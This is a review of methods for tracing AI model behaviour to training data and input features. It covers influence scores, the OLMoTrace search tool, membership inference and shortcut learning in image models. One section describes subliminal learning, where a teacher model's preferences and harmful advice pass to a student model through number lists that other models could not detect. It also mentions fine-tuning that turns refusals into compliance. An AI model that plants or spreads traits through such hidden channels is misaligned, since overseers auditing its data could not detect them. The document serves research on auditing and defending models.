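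Rewriting also worked when the researchers applied the method to refusals of harmful requests. On one test, an OLMo2 model with 7 billion weights scored 0.792 after ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 0.880 after they rewrote the most influential examples as refusals, but 0.795 when they rewrote random ones. Deleting or reweighting the influential examples left the score between 0.779 and 0.784. However, rewriting the influential examples as refusals also lowered the score on a separate test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, from 0.516 to 0.252. Choosing examples by influence made little difference when the researchers rewrote refusals to encourage compliance, which reduced the first score to 0.334 with influential examples and 0.346 with random ones.

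Rewriting adds new information to the training data, so its success does not show that the original answers caused the behaviour. It does suggest that the scores identify questions where changing the answer would have an unusually large effect. This is more useful to a developer trying to change a model's behaviour than to an auditor trying to explain it. Deletion may have worked better for Yu and colleagues because they were tracing individual facts, while the tendency to decline a question could come from thousands of examples, with the remaining ones partly making up for any that are deleted.

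### Toxic language and the unit of attribution

Coalson and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with toxic language in their 2025 paper *IF-GUIDE*. They trained a model with 160 million weights on 1 billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to rank documents by their influence on toxic output. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues describe the experiment and draw lessons from it in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026).

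Dropping the top 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Dropping half the documents reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model worse at language in general. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 21 per cent, and its performance on a test of predicting a passage's last word fell by 13 per cent.

Matlin and colleagues identify three kinds of high-scoring document that the scores did not distinguish. Some scored highly because they shared common words such as "the" with the toxic text. Others were harmless apart from an isolated token with an extreme score. Only the third group contained passages of toxic language. Deleting a whole document also discards the ordinary text around a toxic sentence, which explains some of the damage to the model's general ability.

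Coalson and colleagues then scored individual tokens. They subtracted the influence on non-toxic text, which removes most of the effect of common words, and looked for clusters of tokens with very high scores. These tokens made up about 2 per cent of the text. They penalised the model during training for learning to predict these tokens, rather than deleting them. Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to 1 billion weights, without an unacceptable loss of fluency. Tokens selected with the smallest model also worked for the larger ones.

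However, the larger models trained on the same text, so the experiment does not show whether the findings apply to other data. Matlin and colleagues add that a simple classifier for toxic words might do as well with less computation. Document scores can still help narrow a search, but the part of a document that affected the model may be a few words that a reader would overlook.

### Traits with no visible source

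Some training data affects a model without containing anything a reader would connect to the result. Cloud and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and then had it generate lists of numbers. They filtered out any response that was not just a list of numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

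The researchers also made a teacher that gave harmful advice. Students trained on its number lists picked up some of that behaviour, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Other language models could not detect the traits in the data when asked to. The transfer generally failed when the teacher and student came from different original models, so the lists did not contain information that every model could learn the traits from.

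Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose a teacher and student start from the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output changes by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the table of rates at which the output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by about η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the learning rate. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take the dot product with Δ:

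Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖².

A square cannot be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, including a list of numbers, never moves the student in the opposite direction from the teacher's change and usually moves it at least slightly in the same direction.

The theorem does not guarantee that every trait transfers, because a trait may depend on weights that the number lists hardly affect. It also applies to the owl experiment only by analogy, since that teacher was given a special instruction and its weights were unchanged.

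An accurate influence method might rank these number lists highly for a question about favourite animals. An auditor reading them would probably dismiss them as noise, like the podcast advertisement that ranked first for Cadillac. Or the method might miss them, if each of thousands of lists had only a tiny effect. An auditor therefore cannot rule out a document's influence just because its content looks irrelevant, or clear a dataset just because its top-ranked documents look harmless. Retraining without the suspect data would test the connection directly. If another model generated the data, the auditor also needs to know which model it was and whether it started from the same weights as the audited model.

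## Finding source documents and proving what was in the training data

Influence scores estimate which training examples changed a model's behaviour. Auditors also ask more concrete questions, such as whether an answer repeats a training document, which document supports a claim, or whether a developer trained on a particular book. Researchers approach these questions in four main ways.

| Method | What it needs | What a positive result shows |
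|---|---|---|
| Searching for matching text | The full training data | The same words appear in a training document |
| Ranking supporting sources | A collection of candidate documents | A document probably supports the answer |
| Training a model to name its sources | Control over the training | The model associates the answer with a source |
| Membership inference | The suspect text and access to the model | The model predicts the text unusually well |

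### Searching the training data for matching text

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo models, so anyone can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's entire training data for word-for-word matches with its response. For one model with 32 billion weights, that data contains 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. A search takes about 4.5 seconds.

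The tool is fast because its developers sort the text in advance. They build a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. If the training data were just "the cat sat on the mat", the list would be:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

To trace the phrase "the cat slept", the program finds where it would fit in the list, which is between entries 5 and 6. Texts that begin alike are next to each other, so one of these two entries must begin with the longest match, which here is "the cat". The program finds the right place by repeatedly halving the list, which takes only about 40 steps for 500 billion tokens.

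OLMoTrace repeats this search from each position in the response and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. Two words that each occur once in a million have a product of 10⁻¹², so they are more likely to be kept than four words that each make up 1 per cent of the training data, which have a product of 10⁻⁸. The program then retrieves up to ten documents for each match, merges overlapping results, and uses BM25 keyword scores to rank the documents by relevance to the prompt and response.

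*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes the method as a way to attribute memorised content and illustrates it with a short biography of Celine Dion. One match is "Her career took off when she won the 1988", and the next begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". But if the first match is the longest available, no training document continues it with "Eurovision", and the page it came from may be about somebody else.

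Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the response or as evidence for it. The matching phrase may appear in thousands of documents, or the model may have composed it without relying on any particular document. A matching document can even contradict the response. The words "the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", for example, might come from a list of popular myths. A language model judged the top-ranked document for each of 98 responses and rated 63 per cent of these documents as on the right topic.

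A search for exact matches can also miss the true source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming its variables and functions. A score of 100 meant the true source always ranked first. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method, because each new name interrupted a match. It did better than the competing method on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable or function.

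A match shows that the words were in the training data, and the document often comes with a web address where a user can check the context. A match can also cast doubt on whether a model reasoned its way to an answer. When an Olmo model solved a competition mathematics problem, OLMoTrace found one of the model's calculations, the number of ways to choose 4 items from 10, word for word in the training data.

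### Ranking the documents that support an answer

A supporting document may share few words with the answer, so ranking methods also look for similar meaning. These methods are difficult to test on real data because nobody knows which documents taught the model each fact. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) avoided this problem with FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and events. They trained nine open models, with roughly 1 billion to 8 billion weights, on the collection, asked five short questions about each article, and tested whether various methods could find the article from the model's answer.

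The collection includes paraphrases of each article and other texts based on the same facts, which all count as correct sources. It also includes decoys, which the researchers call anti-documents. These keep the subject, the style and much of the wording, but omit or change the facts needed to answer the questions. For instance, if an article gave an invented composer's birthplace, its decoy might describe the same composer without mentioning the birthplace. A method that only recognises the topic would rank the decoy highly.

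The researchers compared eleven existing methods with two of their own. The first, SteerFuse, combines text similarity with a comparison between the answer and the model's internal state when it reads each document. The second, ScoringModel, is a small network trained on answers whose sources are known. It gives each document a score *s*, and training reduces

−ln[e^(*s* of the correct source) / (sum of e^*s* over the correct source and the wrong documents)].

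The loss is 0.31 when the correct source scores 2 and a single decoy scores 1, and it falls to 0.13 if the source's score rises to 3. Training with decoys thus teaches the network to use the facts that distinguish a source from a similar document. The table shows how often each method placed a correct source among its top ten documents, averaged over the nine models.

| Form of the question | Best existing method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
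|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Content words replaced | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Set in a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect or requiring several steps | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

ScoringModel did best throughout, but for indirect questions it missed the source more than 80 per cent of the time. SteerFuse is weak evidence that the model's internal state reveals the source, since Li and colleagues attribute about 96 per cent of the benefit of combining its two signals to text similarity. The eleven existing methods did not include BM25. It did well on the invented facts of Yu and colleagues and might have been a stronger competitor on the plain questions here.

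An auditor's task would be harder than this benchmark. Every question in FakeWiki has a source in the collection, but a real answer may have none, and a ranking method would still return ten documents. Training ScoringModel also requires many answers with known sources. Li and colleagues present their methods as a way to find documents for a person to inspect, and caution that a high rank does not show that a document caused the answer.

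### Training a model to name its sources

Developers can also prepare for tracing before training by attaching identifiers to the data. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tried this with a model of 1.1 billion weights in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024). They created 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about several invented people, and gave each document an identifier made from those people's surnames. For example, a document about Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston had the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh".

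The model first learned to predict the documents with their identifiers included. The researchers then trained it to answer questions and cite the relevant identifier, using half of the documents, and tested it on the other half. When the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model rarely cited the right source, probably because it had linked the identifier to the document as a whole rather than to each fact.

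Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked better. When the model answered a question correctly, its first citation was right 47.3 per cent of the time, compared with 39.8 per cent with random eight-digit identifiers. But repetition increased the training text by about 80 per cent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Adding the identifier once, and training the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it, did less damage but made answers longer. The model also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders.

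The researchers allowed the model to produce only identifiers that existed in the training data, so even a wrong citation named a real document and could look convincing.

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, identify whole datasets instead of single documents. They trained two models with 8 billion weights on five datasets, including medical conversations, questions about invented authors, and harmful requests. Each example appeared once in its usual form and once with a special "debug" token before the question and a dataset tag after the answer. Training minimised

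ordinary loss + β × (loss on the answer and its tag),

where β sets the importance of the second part. Developers can later add the debug token to a question to make the model name a dataset.

On new questions from the same five datasets, the two models gave the right tag about 96 per cent of the time. A separate classifier with only 1 billion weights, and no access to the two models' weights, was right about 98 per cent of the time. A model can therefore score well on this test by recognising the type of question, without any record of where it learned something.

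WMDP, one of the five datasets, consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Qwen-3-8B answered 77.1 per cent of them correctly before the researchers trained it on any of the datasets, and 78.2 per cent afterwards. Most of the knowledge behind its answers must therefore have come from its original training, which had no tags. Yet the trained model gave the WMDP tag to every test question from that dataset.

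Mo and colleagues argue that the tags reflect more than writing style. The tags still worked when the researchers turned two datasets into multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, and when they asked about the invented authors in new ways. But in both tests the model could use the subject of the question, and the reworded example they give includes the author's name. A stronger test would be to remove a dataset, retrain the model, and see whether it could still give the answers it had attributed to that dataset.

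Developers cannot add these tags to a finished model without further training. Mo and colleagues also warn that someone could train a model to give false tags, and that the method may not work with millions of overlapping sources.

### Testing from outside whether a text was in the training data

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of it in the model's behaviour. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) defined the basic problem as deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data by querying the model. They called this an attack because it can expose private information. For a model trained on hospital records, a positive result could reveal that someone had been a patient.

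The simplest way to test whether a language model was trained on a text is to average the surprisal of the text's tokens. Training lowers the surprisal of the training documents, so an unusually low average suggests that the text was among them. But clichés and legal boilerplate also have low surprisal, whether or not the model trained on that particular copy. A refinement called Min-K% averages only the least probable tokens, because a new text is likely to contain at least a few words to which the model assigns a low probability.

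Researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen training text (a member) above a randomly chosen other text (a non-member). Guessing gives 0.5. *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies that found these tests barely better than guessing for the main training data of large language models. Developers train on so much text, and repeat it so few times, that each document leaves little trace. Many non-members also share phrases with members. Texts used in fine-tuning may be easier to detect because the datasets are smaller.

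### Mistaking topic or date for membership

Some studies report much higher scores, but the test may be detecting another difference between the two groups of texts. WikiMIA, a popular test collection, uses Wikipedia pages about older events as members and pages about events after the model's training as non-members. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) notes that this may introduce a difference in date unrelated to membership. A program could score well just by looking for recent years in the text.

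*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that "blind" tests, which never query the model, could reliably separate members from non-members in the collections it examined. Success on those collections is therefore not evidence that a method detects training data. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) describes the same problem for models that handle images and text. For example, if the members are holiday photographs and the non-members are product photographs, a method can separate them by topic.

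Makhija and colleagues used a model's internal states to detect whether a text was in its training data, and reported an average AUC of 0.85. For one model, they took 2,085 measurements per text, such as how much the representation changes between layers, and trained a classifier on texts already labelled as members or non-members. Some of their test collections were designed to control for date, but they also used WikiMIA, which was not. A classifier with thousands of measurements could learn to recognise recent subject matter, so the result does not establish that internal states reveal membership.

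*OLMo-Detect* (October 2026) is a benchmark that uses Olmo models because their training data are public. It matches members (texts in the training data) and non-members by date, text quality and wording. A second version leaves most of the differences in these features in place, so researchers can compare a method's scores on the two versions to see how far the method relies on them.

Matching does not solve the problem of false alarms. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership tests often flag texts or images that merely resemble a training example. They imagine an auditor using such a test in court to show that a developer had used sensitive data without permission. The developer could discredit the evidence by showing how often the test wrongly flags similar examples.

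Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To prove that a model was trained on a novel, the novelist has to show that a membership inference test would rarely give the same result for a model that wasn't. Measuring this would require training the same model without the novel, which outsiders can't do because they have neither the rest of the training data nor the money.

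Some researchers recommend evidence for which the chance of a false alarm can be known. For example, an author could generate 1,000 random strings, choose one at random as a "canary", and hide it in a web page before publication. A model that was not trained on the page (or a copy of it) has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the canary a higher probability than all the other strings. Authors can also watermark their data, or try to make the model reproduce long passages that it would be very unlikely to produce without training on them. Canaries and watermarks only help authors who add them before a developer collects the text.

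### Limiting the share of false identifications

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) describes a method for identifying training data in a list of suspect texts. The method limits the expected share of wrong selections but doesn't guarantee that any particular selection is right.

The auditor first collects *n* texts that the model cannot have trained on, called the calibration set. These must be similar to the non-members in the suspect list. A membership test then gives every text a score, with lower scores suggesting membership. The conformal p-value of a suspect text is

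*p* = (1 + number of calibration texts with an equal or lower score) / (*n* + 1).

If one of 99 calibration texts scores lower than the suspect text, *p* = 2/100 = 0.02. A text that was not in the training data would get a p-value this low about 2 per cent of the time.

The method then estimates what share of the suspect texts are members. Non-members have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while members' values are mostly low. If values near 1 are only 60 per cent as common as an even spread would produce, about 40 per cent of the texts are probably members. The auditor multiplies every p-value by the estimated share of non-members, which is 0.6 in this example.

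To choose the texts, the auditor lists the *m* adjusted values from lowest to highest and compares the *k*th value with *k*α/*m*, where α is the acceptable share of false identifications. The method selects everything up to the last value that is within its limit. Suppose there are five suspect texts and α is 20 per cent:

| Rank | p-value | Adjusted value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.04 |
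| 2 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.090 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.480 | 0.20 |

The method selects the first three texts. Without the adjustment, it would select only two. The proof of the error limit assumes many suspect texts, so a real list would have to be much longer than this one.

In one experiment on WikiMIA with a target error rate of 5 per cent, 4.9 per cent of the method's selections were wrong, compared with 13.1 per cent for a rival method. However, the method misses most of the training data. Across three models and three membership scores, it found between 0.5 and 5.9 per cent of the members with a target of 10 per cent, and between 10 and 53 per cent with a target of 30 per cent. A text's absence from the selection is therefore very weak evidence that the developer did not use it.

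The guarantee also depends on the choice of calibration texts. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest using material published after the model was trained, which the model cannot have seen, but the difference in dates can again distort the result. Suppose a publisher suspects that a developer trained a model on its old novels, and the publisher calibrates the test with new ones. The model may predict older prose better in general, so the test could give low p-values even for old novels that were not in the training data. Unpublished work from the same period would be a better comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee may fail if the calibration texts differ substantially from the suspect ones.

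### Records and disclosure laws

Good records would make much of this tracing unnecessary. In the years before large chatbots, researchers proposed documenting datasets with datasheets, which describe a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing and suitable uses. Such records can rule out some explanations. For example, the published account of Olmo 3's filters shows that its developers kept only English web documents. But Mo and colleagues point out that such documentation is not linked to the answers a model later generates.

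*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes attribution as largely unsolved, partly because it requires information about training data that commercial services do not provide.

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, including open ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Companies with models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets.

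In the Commission's template for the EU summary, companies must give the types of data, their approximate size and the main public datasets. They must also say whether they used licensed data, users' data or AI-generated data. For websites, they list the top 10 per cent of domain names by the amount of content collected, and small companies give a shorter list.

The summary is not enough to trace a single claim. If a model gives the moon's diameter, the summary might show that the developer collected pages from a certain encyclopedia, but not which pages or versions, whether they passed the filters, or whether they affected the answer. A website's absence from the list also proves little, because the developer can leave out 90 per cent of the domains. The Act separately requires most providers to keep technical documentation for regulators, including where the data came from and how they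 selected it, but this need not identify individual documents either.

The summary is more useful for deciding where to look. A publisher that finds its website on the list has grounds to ask the developer for more information. The dates when the developer collected web pages can also help an auditor choose calibration texts that the model cannot have trained on.

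## Which features of the input a model relies on

An auditor could not tell which parts of an input a model uses even from a complete record of its training data. A model that detects disease in X-rays might rely on the lungs, or on letters a technician printed in the corner. Auditors can investigate this with feature attribution methods, which divide a model's output among the features of the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence.

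### Dividing an output among features

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the model's output and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides the score of every unit among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. If unit *j* has the value *a*ⱼ, and its connection to unit *k* in the next layer has the weight *w*ⱼₖ, then its relevance *R*ⱼ is

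*R*ⱼ = Σₖ (*a*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ / Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢₖ) *R*ₖ.

Suppose a tiny network receives two numbers for each X-ray, the cloudiness of the lungs, *x*₁, and the amount of printed text, *x*₂. It calculates *h*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *h*₂ = 2*x*₂, and its score for disease is *h*₁ + 2*h*₂. An image with *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1 gives *h*₁ = 3 and *h*₂ = 2, for a score of 7. LRP divides this score in three steps:

1. Of the 7, 3 comes from *h*₁ and 4 from *h*₂.
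2. Of the 3 from *h*₁, 2 comes from the lungs and 1 from the text.
3. All of the 4 from *h*₂ comes from the text.

The text therefore accounts for 5 of the 7 and the lungs for only 2. The parts add up to the score, a property called conservation.

### Explaining why a model treats two inputs as similar

A self-supervised image model often produces a representation rather than a disease score, but an auditor can still ask why two images have similar representations. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP, which divides the similarity among pairs of features, one from each image. BiLRP needs no labels because the similarity is the dot product of the model's two representations.

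In the tiny network, the representation is the pair (*h*₁, *h*₂). The image above has the representation (3, 2). A second image, with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 2, has the representation (3, 4). Their similarity is 3 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 17.

BiLRP applies LRP to each number in the two representations and multiplies the results. The first number is 2 + 1 (lungs plus text) in one image and 1 + 2 in the other, so their product expands into four terms. The second number is 2 in one image and 4 in the other, all from text, so it adds 2 × 4 = 8 to the text-text term.

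| | Lungs in second image | Text in second image |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs in first image | 2 | 4 |
| Text in first image | 1 | 2 + 8 = 10 |

The entries add up to 17, so the match between the two texts accounts for more than half of the similarity. In general, if *R*ᵢᵢ′ is the relevance of feature *i* in one image and feature *i*′ in the other, conservation means that

Σᵢᵢ′ *R*ᵢᵢ′ = similarity.

Eberle and colleagues proved this for networks that replace negative values with zero and have no biases (constants added to a unit's input). Conservation does not show that the division is correct, since many other divisions would also add up to 17.

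To test how BiLRP divides credit among pairs of input features, the researchers trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, a task where they knew which pairs should get the credit. BiLRP came closer to the right answer than three simpler methods. When they applied it to an ordinary image network, they found that two frames of a football video had similar representations partly because of a motionless corner flag behind the player.

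### Printed text in chest X-rays

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) used these methods to look for shortcuts in models trained without task labels. The title of their paper, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended cues. The figures below come from the 2024 preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*.

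One of the models was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and captions. CLIP had learned to match images from the internet with their accompanying text. Kauffmann and colleagues used PubMedCLIP's representations to build a COVID-19 classifier under conditions like those early in the pandemic, when few examples were available. They combined 2,597 older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none showing COVID-19, with 535 from a collection on GitHub, 342 of which showed the disease.

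| Test images | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.6% | 14% |
| GitHub only | 75.2% | 40% |
| NIH only | 100% | 0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on images with the disease and the accuracy on images without it. The test set had 70 images without COVID-19, 25 from GitHub and 45 from the NIH, which supplied no images with the disease. The classifier raised 10 false alarms, all on GitHub images, a false alarm rate of 40 per cent for that source. This was not visible in the overall figure because the classifier raised no false alarms on the NIH images. The 40 per cent is imprecise because it is based on only 25 images, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 21 to 61 per cent.

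BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP gave pairs of COVID-19 images similar representations largely because both had text printed on them. LRP then showed that the classifier treated some of these marks as evidence of COVID-19, and treated marks in the upper right corner, common in the NIH images, as evidence against it. GitHub images without COVID-19 had different marks, so the classifier often misclassified them. An auditor could have found the uneven error rates by comparing the two sources, but only with a record of where each image came from, which BiLRP did not require.

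### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

Kauffmann and colleagues ran similar tests on CLIP and on SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models that learned by matching views of the same image. They trained simple classifiers on each model's representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. For comparison, they tested a network trained on labelled images.

BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the lower left corner. To test this, the researchers added a similar logo to every truck picture. In pictures of fish, all three self-supervised models responded to the people holding the fish, with CLIP focusing on faces and the other two on bodies. So the researchers tested the classifiers on only the pictures with people, and adjusted the mix of fish so that the presence of a person no longer indicated the correct class.

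| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck result is convincing because only the logo changed. CLIP's errors also fit the explanation. In 55.1 per cent of them, it classified another vehicle as a garbage truck, compared with under 15 per cent for the other models.

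The fish result is less clear. More than 70 per cent of the errors by SimCLR and Barlow Twins put a fish in one of the six classes most often photographed with people, compared with 55.4 per cent for the network trained with labels. However, all four models were also less accurate on pictures without people than on the original set, so the change in the mix of fish may explain part of the drop.

### Missed defects in factory inspection

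The third test was of anomaly detection, in which a system learns what normal products look like and flags unusual ones. Kauffmann and colleagues studied D2Neighbors, a simple detector that compares a photograph pixel by pixel with photographs of products without defects. The anomaly score is roughly the squared distance to the nearest of those photographs. The researchers used five kinds of product on which the detector performed well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

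LRP showed that most of each score came from the defect, but some came from the background. To find out what in the background mattered, the researchers split each image into patterns ranging from coarse to fine, then rebuilt the image from them. This leaves the score unchanged but lets LRP divide it among the patterns. The background's contribution came mostly from the finest patterns, such as wood grain and toothbrush bristles.

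They then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out jagged edges. The share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

Better images made the detector worse because smoothing removed fine noise that had been adding to its scores. Suppose the detector flags any score above 10, and a scratched bottle scores 6 for the scratch and 5 for the noise. If smoothing lowers the noise score to 1, the total falls from 11 to 7 and the bottle passes inspection. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares internal features of a trained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

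### Why ordinary tests miss shortcuts

Developers usually test a model on examples set aside from the same collection as the training data. If garbage trucks in the training pictures tend to have a logo, so do those in the test pictures, and a model that uses the logo gets them right. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that this inflates the results both when developers choose a model and when they evaluate it. The shortcut causes errors later, when the logo appears on something else or the factory changes its software.

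Anyone who builds on a flawed representation can inherit the flaw. The COVID-19 classifier was a linear classifier, and Kauffmann and colleagues write its score for a new image *x* as

*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ αᵢ × (similarity of *x* to training image *i*) + θ,

where training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant θ. If the similarities depend on printed text, the score can depend on it too, even though nobody told the classifier to use text. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from the team's research institute in Berlin, attributes PubMedCLIP's use of text to CLIP itself and calls such widely used models a single point of failure.

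Inheritance is a risk but not certain, because the weights αᵢ may cancel out the influence of the text if the text is uninformative in the training examples. But a developer would have to repeat that correction for every new task, and it may fail if the representation contains little information about the relevant feature, such as the fish.

### The learning method and the data

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the models' inductive biases than to the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of a photograph. A person in the centre is likely to appear in both crops, so a model can match them by recognising the person and does not need to recognise the fish. CLIP has to match images with text, and printed words and faces often help with this. Every model received the same truck pictures containing the logo, but only CLIP relied on it.

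This comparison doesn't fully separate the two causes, because CLIP also learned from different data. The factory test is better evidence, because the researchers changed only the formula for distance. With squared differences, 100 background pixels that each differ by 0.1 count as much as one defective pixel that differs by 1. With absolute differences, the background pixels count ten times as much as the defective one, and with fourth powers, a hundredth as much. All three detectors used the same training images and had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 before the change in software. After it, the score was 0.74 with absolute differences, 0.80 with squares and 0.83 with fourth powers.

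The data still matter, because a logo helps to identify garbage trucks only if it appears more often on them than on other vehicles. Collecting more pictures of the same kind would not change this pattern or the model's preference for text.

### Removing a shortcut

An attribution can guide a repair because it shows which features a model uses. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. Removing five of these parts raised accuracy on trucks with the added logo from 80.5 to 85.0 per cent, with no loss on the original pictures. When they removed twenty, accuracy fell to 81.2 per cent on both sets, so the repair can also damage useful features.

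For the factory detectors, the researchers blurred every image slightly before training and testing. With the new software, this raised D2Neighbors' F1 score from 0.80 to 0.93 and PatchCore's from 0.85 to 0.96. Both detectors also improved on the original images. They report no repair for PubMedCLIP or for the models that responded to people instead of fish. Whether a repair is suitable also depends on the task. Text is a distraction when classifying trucks but not when reading road signs, and blurring could hide very fine scratches.

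Delzer and Bender compared five ways of repairing image classifiers when data are scarce and the shortcut is strong. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender helped to develop, was the most consistent. It slightly changes images to reverse the model's decision, then adds them to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the answer. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. But four of the five methods needed labels showing which images contained the shortcut, and an automatic tool for producing these labels worked poorly on complex features. The validation sets also had too few images without the shortcut for the best settings to be chosen reliably.

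### Shortcuts in other medical models

Other studies have looked for shortcuts in medical models by comparing groups of patients. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube visible on an X-ray, so a model can learn to look for the tube. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models related to CLIP. Five detected collapsed lungs better when patients had drains. The sixth did no better than chance at recognising the condition in a separate test.

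*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) followed up on one of the six, MedCLIP, and found a much smaller difference. A classifier trained on MedCLIP's representations to detect collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. The drain labels were unreliable, since three of five images the researchers inspected had a visible drain despite a "no drain" label. The paper's evidence for a shortcut in this model is therefore weak.

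The evidence is stronger in pathology, where models examine microscope images of tissue. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and these differences affect the images. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found the 50 nearest neighbours of each image in a model's representation space and calculated

robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital).

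If 30 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the hospital, the index is 0.75. Of ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. The researchers also examined the neighbours that led a simple classifier to choose the wrong cancer type. By chance, a fifth of these would have come from the same hospital as the misclassified image, but for the model Phikon-v2, more than 95 per cent of the closest ones came from that hospital.

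*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 20 models and found weaknesses in all of them. Several of the researchers also worked on the study by Kauffmann and colleagues. According to BIFOLD, simple classifiers could identify the hospital from the models' representations with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant sample as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue. Corrections applied after training reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

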